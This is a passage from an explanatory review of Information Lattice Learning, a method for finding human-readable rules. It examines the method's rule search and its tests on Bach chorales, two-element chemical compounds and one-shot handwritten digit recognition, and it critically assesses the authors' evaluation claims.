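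They also prove that every partition, however arbitrary, comes from some set of moves. For example, swapping 1 with 4, 4 with 6, and 2 with 5 gives {1, 4, 6}, {2, 5}, {3}. The program's partitions are therefore readable because it is limited to familiar moves such as shifts and reflections, not just because they come from symmetries.

The method can also fail to group points that belong together if the route between them leaves the region being examined. Suppose the program is restricted to the four corners of a unit square, and the permitted moves are adding 1 to both coordinates and reversing both signs. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong together, but the route between them passes through (−1, 0), outside the square. Yu and colleagues therefore enlarge the region until the grouping stops changing. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, and that for arbitrary symmetries no algorithm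 can always decide whether two points belong together.

Finally, the program sorts the partitions from coarse to fine and adds missing joins and meets. This can produce groupings that nobody specified. For example, if you start with the three partitions of the die, this step adds the partition {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5}, {6}. A single join is easy to understand because it applies two criteria at once, but a join of meets of joins is not, so the program often stops early.

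### Searching for rules

In the second phase, ILL looks for the set of rules R that best rebuilds the signal ξ:

minimise Δ(↑R, ξ), subject to:

- no rule in R is coarser than another
- H(r) ≤ ε for every rule r in R

ILL lifts the rules to get the signal ↑R. Δ measures the distance between ↑R and the original signal, for example by KL divergence, and ε is the entropy cap.

Trying every set of rules would take too long, so ILL adds one rule at a time. In each round it lifts the current rules, projects the result onto every partition still available, and finds the partition where the rebuilt signal differs most from the original. It adds the rule for that partition and drops any coarser rule that the new one makes redundant. When the largest remaining gap is small enough, it raises the cap and continues. Choosing the largest gap doesn't guarantee the best set of rules, but it lets the program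 lift only once per round instead of once per candidate.

The next table shows each step of this procedure for the die, using the least-squares lifting, KL divergence for the gaps, and no minimum gap. The partitions are the three from the start, their join from the completion step, and the one that separates all six faces.

| Cap in bits | Rule added | Gap in bits | Rule dropped | Rebuilt faces 1 to 6 |
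|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Odd–even | 0.029 | None | 0.200, 0.133, 0.200, 0.133, 0.200, 0.133 |
| 1.0 | Small–large | 0.004 | None | 0.208, 0.142, 0.208, 0.142, 0.183, 0.117 |
| 1.6 | Pairs | 0.010 | Small–large | 0.183, 0.117, 0.233, 0.167, 0.183, 0.117 |
| 2.0 | {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5}, {6} | 0.004 | Odd–even | 0.175, 0.125, 0.225, 0.175, 0.200, 0.100 |
| 2.5 | All six faces | 0.099 | Both remaining rules | 0.100, 0.200, 0.300, 0.100, 0.200, 0.100 |

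This sequence is a rule trace like MUS-ROVER's, and a reader can stop at whatever level of difficulty suits them. The trace also shows when simple rules explain little. A fair die is 0.139 bits from this one, and after four rules the rebuilt die is still 0.099 bits away. Only the complete list of probabilities reduces the distance to zero, so the die has little of the structure that these partitions can describe.

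The same procedure works on an image, where a rule records how much ink falls in each region. Yu and colleagues run it on a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten 7, using a small lattice of 21 partitions. One early rule divides the image into four vertical strips and another divides it into four horizontal strips, each seven pixels wide. A later rule replaces both by recording the ink in each of the 16 blocks where the strips cross.

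MUS-ROVER's student and teacher are a special case of this search. The student lifts the rules to get a distribution over chords, and the teacher projects that distribution to find the largest gap. MUS-ROVER II already had the entropy limit, the minimum gap and the ban on coarser rules. ILL adds symmetries and lattice completion as sources of partitions and extends the procedure to signals other than music.

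### How much musical knowledge is built in

In 2022, Yu and colleagues wrote that ILL could rediscover much of music theory with "no musical knowledge built in", only the Core Knowledge priors. The lack of built-in musical knowledge matters because a program can hardly discover concepts of music theory that it started with.

The claim doesn't hold for the first MUS-ROVER, because two of its five hand-designed descriptors relied on division by 12, which amounts to telling the program about octaves. The 2018 paper cites those descriptors as an example of hand design, but its own application to music limits the search to periods of at most 12 because an octave has 12 semitones. The paper calls this limit a design choice. The 2022 article also gives mod 12 as an example of a simple seed.

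The 2023 version is much more convincing because it uses the same lattice for music and chemistry and includes every period from 2 to 19. The search selected 12 for Bach's notes and 8 for chemical elements. Nobody had singled out either number in advance, so the difference must have come from the data.

Some musical knowledge still comes in with the data. MIDI numbers follow the formula m = 69 + 12 log₂(f/440), where f is the frequency in hertz, so the scale already divides each octave into twelve equal steps. In raw frequencies, successive As are at 440, 880 and 1,760 hertz, and no fixed period would separate them from the other notes. ILL has to find that 12 is the important period, but it works on a scale that musicians designed to make octaves regular.

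The chorales are also all transposed to C before the program processes them, which helps it find the diatonic scale. If they were left in their original keys, the soprano's histogram would mix several scales, and if all twelve keys were equally common, its bars would be about the same height. Rules about intervals would still hold, because changing key moves both voices by the same amount. A run on the chorales in their original keys would show how much the transposition contributes.

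ILL has no rules of harmony built in, and since 2023 its seeds have not included the octave. That is a significant achievement, but someone who applies ILL to a less familiar subject may not know which scale or alignment will make the patterns regular.

### Rules as parts of a graphical model

In June 2026, Yu and Varshney restated ILL in terms of probabilistic graphical models, which use graphs to show how the variables in a distribution depend on one another. This version applies when the signal is a probability distribution. Each partition then defines a new variable, such as whether the die shows an odd or an even face, and a rule is the distribution of that variable, called a marginal distribution. A set of rules therefore constrains the marginals, and lifting chooses one of the distributions that satisfy those constraints.

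With Shannon lifting, the probability of each point is a product of factors, one for each rule. For the die, an odd face gets a factor of 0.6 and an even face 0.4, while a small face gets 0.35 and a large one 0.3. Face 1 is odd and small, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. Face 6 is even and large, so its probability is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Least-squares lifting doesn't multiply factors. For this die it adds instead, so an odd face's probability is always 0.067 higher than that of an even face of the same size.

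The arrows in the lattice show only that one partition is coarser than another. A Bayesian network, a type of graphical model, also consists of points joined by arrows, but its arrows describe how the probability of one variable depends on others. ILL searches the lattice for a graphical model, which consists of the rules it selects.

Yu and Varshney also propose a single score for a set of rules:

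L(R) = D(p ‖ ↑R) + α|R| + β Σ H(r) + γ Ω(R)

The first term is the KL divergence of the original distribution p from the rebuilt one. The others penalise the number of rules, their total entropy, and the complexity of their descriptions, weighted by α, β and γ (this γ is not the minimum gap from the search). Summing the entropies is an improvement on the average used in 2016. But the paper gives no formula for Ω, so the score doesn't yet define which descriptions count as simple. The score also suits Shannon lifting better than least squares, because the first term is infinite whenever least squares gives zero probability to an outcome that does happen.

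The authors acknowledge limits to this reading. The method makes no causal claims, and it can require a lot of computation. A symmetry can involve every coordinate at once, which makes standard algorithms for graphical models computationally demanding, and lifting is slow when there are many possible points. The shares in each rule also have sampling error when data are limited, and the authors leave it to future work to carry this uncertainty through to the rebuilt distribution.

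Different sets of rules can also rebuild the same signal. For example, another die might have shares of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12 for the groups {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5} and {6}. Shannon lifting gives the same probabilities from this one rule as from the odd–even and small–large rules together. Readers may prefer the two simple rules, but the rebuilt signal gives no reason to choose them. This is awkward for a method meant to explain "what makes X an X", because several answers may be equally accurate. Yu and Varshney suggest a Bayesian version of ILL that would assign probabilities to competing sets of rules to show how ambiguous an explanation is.

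## What the tests in music, chemistry and digit recognition showed

Yu, Varshney and their co-authors tested their method most thoroughly on music, where they could compare its rules with a syllabus and ask students to interpret them. The chemistry test was much smaller, and the work on handwritten digits used a different procedure that shares only some of ILL's ideas.

### A university syllabus as the benchmark

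For the 2023 paper, Yu and colleagues drew up a list of 75 topics from a review course at the University of Illinois School of Music that covers the full series of theory classes. They looked for each topic among the rules from Bach's 370 chorales.

| Result | Topics | Share of 68 | Share of all 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 45 | 66% | 60% |
| Hinted at | 18 | 26% | 24% |
| Missed | 5 | 7% | 7% |
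| Set aside | 7 | Not counted | 9% |

They set aside seven topics, including accents and some chords that depend on spelling, because these need more information than pitch and duration. In the key of C, for example, a German sixth chord contains A♭, C, E♭ and F♯. A dominant seventh chord on A♭ has G♭ in place of F♯, but these are the same piano key, so the two chords have identical MIDI numbers. Leaving such topics out is fair for measuring how well the program learns from the data it gets, but 60% is the better figure for how much of the course it covers.

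The 18 topics "hinted at" mostly concern harmonic function, changes of key and musical form. A chord's function is its role in a progression. In C major, for example, F major and D minor chords both tend to lead to G, and theorists call both predominants. ILL groups chords by the notes they contain and counts how often one group follows another. To discover functions, it would have to group chords by what tends to follow them. Form is even harder to capture, because a sonata form spans a whole movement and each rule depends on only the previous few chords. Yu and colleagues say the program captures these topics implicitly. That seems generous, since no rule describes them. They estimate that grouping the transitions themselves could raise coverage to 84% of the full list at best.

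In the paper's table, ILL covers 34 of the 43 topics in the first nine lectures, which teach the basics, but only 11 of the 32 in the remaining lectures.

The authors did the matching themselves, and their table shows more about which rules the system can express than about which ones it learned. For each covered topic, it lists a set of partitions and an n-gram length, but not the rule itself. Six topics, including half cadences, deceptive cadences and three lectures on applied chords, have identical entries, as do another six, including passing tones, suspensions and anticipations. An entry like this shows where a rule about suspensions might be found, but not what the program learned about them. Other topics, such as pitch class and interval, are concepts the program can form with division and subtraction before it processes any Bach.

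A second comparison has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues checked ILL against five operations that the music theorist Dmitri Tymoczko uses to describe chords. ILL found four of them: shifting notes by octaves, reordering voices, transposing, and turning a chord upside down. The fifth, adding a voice that doubles an existing note, is not a mathematical symmetry. The other four are symmetries that the program can build from its seeds, so they do not depend on the chorales.

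Some of the rules clearly do come from the data. After a dominant seventh chord, for instance, the most common next chord in one histogram is the tonic triad with its root doubled, as textbooks recommend. The best evidence that ILL can also pick out the important rules is a smaller run on soprano and bass alone, using the general lattice that the authors also applied to chemistry. The search selected these rules, in this order:

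1. The soprano is higher than the bass.
2. Each voice keeps mostly to its own range.
3. The soprano mostly uses the diatonic scale.
4. The bass does too.
5. The two voices mostly form consonant intervals.

These are almost all of the main rules for single chords in two-voice counterpoint, and the program chose them from many alternatives. It would be useful to repeat this with four voices and longer contexts, and to have theorists who did not build the system match its selections to the syllabus.

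### Figured soprano and the interval of intervals

Besides the unusual tritone resolutions, Yu and coauthors list two main findings that interested their colleagues at the School of Music.

Figured bass is a traditional shorthand that identifies a chord by the intervals above its lowest note. ILL can do the same from any voice, and "figured soprano" counts down from the top. The researchers compare the four versions by entropy. Figured bass has 4.34 bits, soprano 4.76, alto 4.78 and tenor 4.80. The bass figure is equivalent to about 20 equally common options, and the others to 27 or 28, which supports the traditional choice of the bass. The soprano is only 0.02 bits below the alto, which hardly supports singling it out as the next best way to explain Bach.

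In their 2022 article, Yu and colleagues describe figured soprano as independently confirmed. They say that Casey Sokol, a music professor at York University in Canada, developed the idea at about the same time as they did. Sokol recommends it as a creative exercise and says that such exercises are "not anything new in their ideation". It is encouraging that a musician finds the idea useful, but his recommendation doesn't confirm a discovery about the chorales.

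The "interval of intervals" is the difference between neighboring gaps in a chord. The chord (76, 72, 67, 60) has gaps of 4, 5 and 7 semitones from top to bottom, so the gaps grow by 1 and then by 2. Yu and colleagues suggest that this could reveal a new small-scale structure in chords, and report that such rules appeared in several traces. Those appearances are evidence of a regularity, but they don't yet show that it is important. Textbooks already advise composers to leave wider gaps near the bass, so the new rules may partly restate this advice.

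### Asking students to read the rules

The student study was the only music test in which people outside the project had to interpret the rules. *Human Evaluation of Interpretability* reports it in full. The participants were 23 students on a degree programme in computing and music at Illinois, none of whom had seen the system's rules before. For homework, they had two weeks to interpret 25 histograms, 11 about single chords and 14 about pairs of successive chords. The instructions took about an hour to read and explained eight terms, such as "window" and "n-gram".

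For each histogram, the students wrote whether it agreed or disagreed with music theory they knew, and whether it suggested anything new. They got no credit for just restating the numbers in words. If one chord type had a 90% share, for example, they had to identify that chord in musical terms.

Each rule was worth two points. The researchers had chosen the histograms so that each contained one familiar concept, plus either a second familiar one or something strange. They drew up a list of keywords for marking. After the deadline, they went through the list with the students and teaching staff in an 80-minute class, spending a little over three minutes per rule. Students could object to a keyword or argue for a new one, and the researchers added the new ones that the class generally accepted. They then marked the answers by hand.

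Five students did not do the homework. Of the other 18, ten scored at least 40 out of 50, including three who got full marks, and six scored below 30, the pass mark used in the 2022 article.

Students often reversed the conditional probabilities in the two-chord rules. Suppose Bach wrote 100 dominant sevenths, followed 90 of them with a C major chord, and wrote 1,000 C major chords in total. A C major chord then follows a dominant seventh 90% of the time, but only 9% of C major chords come after a dominant seventh. Students who made this mistake would read the 90% as the share of C major chords that come after a dominant seventh. Yu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to unfamiliarity with n-grams. But many people find conditional probabilities confusing, and most rules about movement between chords depend on them, so this also limits how readable the format is.

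The study gives decent evidence that students with some training can connect many of these histograms to music theory, but weaker evidence that they can understand new discoveries, because every histogram included something they could have met in class. Students could add keywords after submitting their work. This was sensible, since a researcher's list will miss some good answers, but it probably raised the scores. The study had no comparison group working with another format, such as a table of chords or a conventional statistical summary.

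The homework used only rules described by simple arithmetic because the students had not studied group theory. It therefore did not test whether anyone could read the symmetry descriptions, which are half of ILL's vocabulary.

### How the authors reached a causability score of 0.82

Yu and colleagues also report a "causability" score, which is supposed to measure how well an explanation gives an expert a causal understanding. Holzinger and colleagues proposed the scale in 2020. Users rate ten statements, such as "I understood the explanations within the context of my work", from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50.

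The authors did not give the students this questionnaire. They assigned the ratings themselves, using the homework marks for four of them:

| Homework mark | Students | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 to 39 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 to 29 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 to 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Below 10 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 73/18, or about 4.06, which they rounded to 4 and used for all four statements. The other six ratings were 3, 5, 5, 5, 2 and 5. The total is 41 out of 50, or 0.82.

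Some of these ratings are hard to defend. The authors gave 5 to "I did not need support to understand the explanations" because the students worked independently. But the assignment ruled out group work and office hours, so students couldn't get support even if they needed it. The authors also used the marks to rate four statements, including one about whether the explanations helped the user understand causality. Naming a chord correctly doesn't show that they did, and as Yu and Varshney acknowledge, the rules are not causal by themselves. The marks are informative on their own, but the score of 0.82 adds little to them and can't be compared with scores from users who filled in the questionnaire.

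### Chemical elements and the octave

The chemistry run used the same lattice and search settings as the soprano and bass analysis. Yu and colleagues took two-element compounds from the Materials Project, a database of materials, and wrote each as a pair of atomic numbers, so sodium chloride became (11, 17). The signal was a 20-by-20 grid marking which pairs occur, with each axis running from hydrogen to calcium.

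ILL first found that the second element is never argon, potassium or calcium. The next three rules use remainders after division by 8. Fluorine is element 9 and chlorine is 17, so both leave a remainder of 1, and both often come second in a formula. Lithium, sodium and potassium (3, 11 and 19) leave 3 and often come first. The last rule concerns the difference between the two atomic numbers. Sodium and chlorine differ by 6, and magnesium and oxygen by 4. Both differences are common and match familiar combinations of chemical groups.

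Three of the music rules have almost the same form, with 12 in place of 8. Yu and colleagues conclude that two elements in a compound are like two notes in a chord. The parallel holds arithmetically, since notes twelve semitones apart belong to the same pitch class, and elements eight places apart in this part of the periodic table usually belong to the same chemical group.

The parallel with the octave holds only up to calcium. The next halogen after chlorine is bromine, element 35, 18 places later. Dividing 35 by 8 leaves 3, so the rule would put bromine with lithium and sodium. It would also put iron, element 26, with the noble gases helium and neon. The MIDI scale, by contrast, repeats every 12 semitones throughout its range.

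Bromine would also break the first rule. ILL grouped argon, potassium and calcium by dividing atomic numbers by 18 and keeping the whole-number part, which puts elements 18 to 35 together. That range includes bromine, which comes second in potassium bromide, so "never" would be false if the data included that compound. Even within the first 20 elements, the rule holds for two different reasons. Argon hardly forms compounds, and chemists conventionally write metals such as potassium and calcium first.

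The run therefore shows that the same starting functions can find a useful pattern in a second subject, but not that ILL can recover the periodic table. Yu and colleagues describe that as a goal of continuing work. Extending the grid to heavier elements would be an easy and informative test, since no single period fits the whole table.

### Recognising digits from one example

ILL is not a classifier, so Yu and colleagues combined its idea of symmetry with a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new image the label of the most similar example. They measured similarity by how smoothly one image could be deformed into another. For example, a slightly tilted 1 needs only a small deformation to match an upright 1. This variant has no histograms or rule trace, so we can infer little from its accuracy about the rules in the other tests.

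On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the classifier reached nearly 75% accuracy with one example of each digit and 90% with ten. It beat TextCaps, then a leading neural network for small data sets, at every size compared up to 20 examples per digit, though the gap narrowed as the number grew. TextCaps needed at least four examples per digit to run. With 51 images selected by hand or by computer, the ILL variant still reached 90%, while TextCaps fell to about 32%. TextCaps dates from 2019, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

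Yu, Mineyev and colleagues developed the idea further in *Learning from One and Only One Shot* (2022), which the journal npj Artificial Intelligence published in July 2025. The method treats each image as a painting on a rubber sheet and looks for a way to stretch the sheet that makes one image match another with as little distortion as possible.

To measure the distortion, the program lays a grid over the sheet and calculates log(new length / old length) for each edge. The distortion is the largest difference between neighbouring edges, which meet at 45 degrees. If the whole image doubles in size, every edge has the same value, log 2, so the distortion is zero. If only the width doubles, a horizontal edge has a value of 0.69, a diagonal one 0.46 and a vertical one 0, so the distortion is 0.46. Moving or rotating the whole image also produces no distortion. In principle, a 6 could therefore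 turn into a 9 with zero distortion, although the search starts from the unrotated image and may never reach that rotation.

The search is difficult because small adjustments can lead to a poor match that no further small adjustment improves. The program therefore starts with blurred images and moves only the four corners of the sheet. For a 28-by-28 image, this leaves 10 numbers to adjust instead of 1,570. The program then sharpens the images and adds more control points.

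In the 2022 preprint, Yu and colleagues reported 80% accuracy on MNIST with one example per digit and 90% with four. The method needed 11 or 12 examples of each handwritten letter to reach 75%. In Omniglot, a test with characters from many alphabets, the program sees one example of each of 20 characters and has to classify new drawings of them. It got 27 of the 400 tasks wrong, an error rate of 6.75%, compared with 4.5% for people. Only one program on the leaderboard, BPL, did better. BPL was built for the challenge and also used recordings of pen strokes and a separate set of training characters.

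The Omniglot result supports calling the method nearly human-level better than the MNIST result does. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reported that the best networks, given plenty of training data, had an error rate of 0.2% on MNIST, very close to human performance. An error rate of 10% is far from that. It may still be good for a learner who has seen only four examples of each digit, but it is hard to find people for a fair comparison because adults already know the digits.

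Most one-shot methods instead learn first from a large set of related classes, as IEEE's *One shot learning* explains, and use the single example only to place the new class within what they have learned. Large general-purpose models take this much further and can now read ordinary handwritten digits without any examples in the prompt. The rubber-sheet method is therefore now interesting mainly because it needs no prior training and produces a deformation that people can watch, rather than for its accuracy.

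The method's main limitation is that Yu and colleagues tested it only on simple images, namely greyscale characters and doodles. They proposed turning photographs into simple icons first, but did not build that step. According to Wevolver's *One short learning approach inspired by human intuition*, a conference rejected an earlier version of the paper. Some reviewers thought the method suited only images with simple structure, and others doubted it would scale. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method's lead shrinks as training data grow, because a single bad example can mislead a nearest-neighbour classifier.

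### Use outside the group

Other researchers have taken little notice of ILL. In May 2026, Stony Brook University's page for the 2023 paper by Yu and colleagues listed four citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Scopus misses some publications, but four is few for a method that its authors present as a general framework. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the music, chemistry or digit results.

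The clearest practical use of ILL is still the researchers' own software, Kocree's platform Muosaic. Users cut melodies, rhythms and arrangements from existing music and combine them into new pieces, according to the University of Illinois Research Park's *Kocree*. In the 2022 article, Yu and colleagues give the example of combining the melody and harmony of "Happy Birthday" with the rhythm and texture of a Mozart piano sonata. The software uses ILL's hierarchy to separate these layers and recombine them.

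The group also tried the platform with young people interested in hip hop and reports that they found it easy and engaging. Readable musical concepts are promising for this use because they let people say what they want to change without editing every note. The trial did not test whether the rules are accurate or whether ILL works better than simpler ways of separating melody from rhythm.
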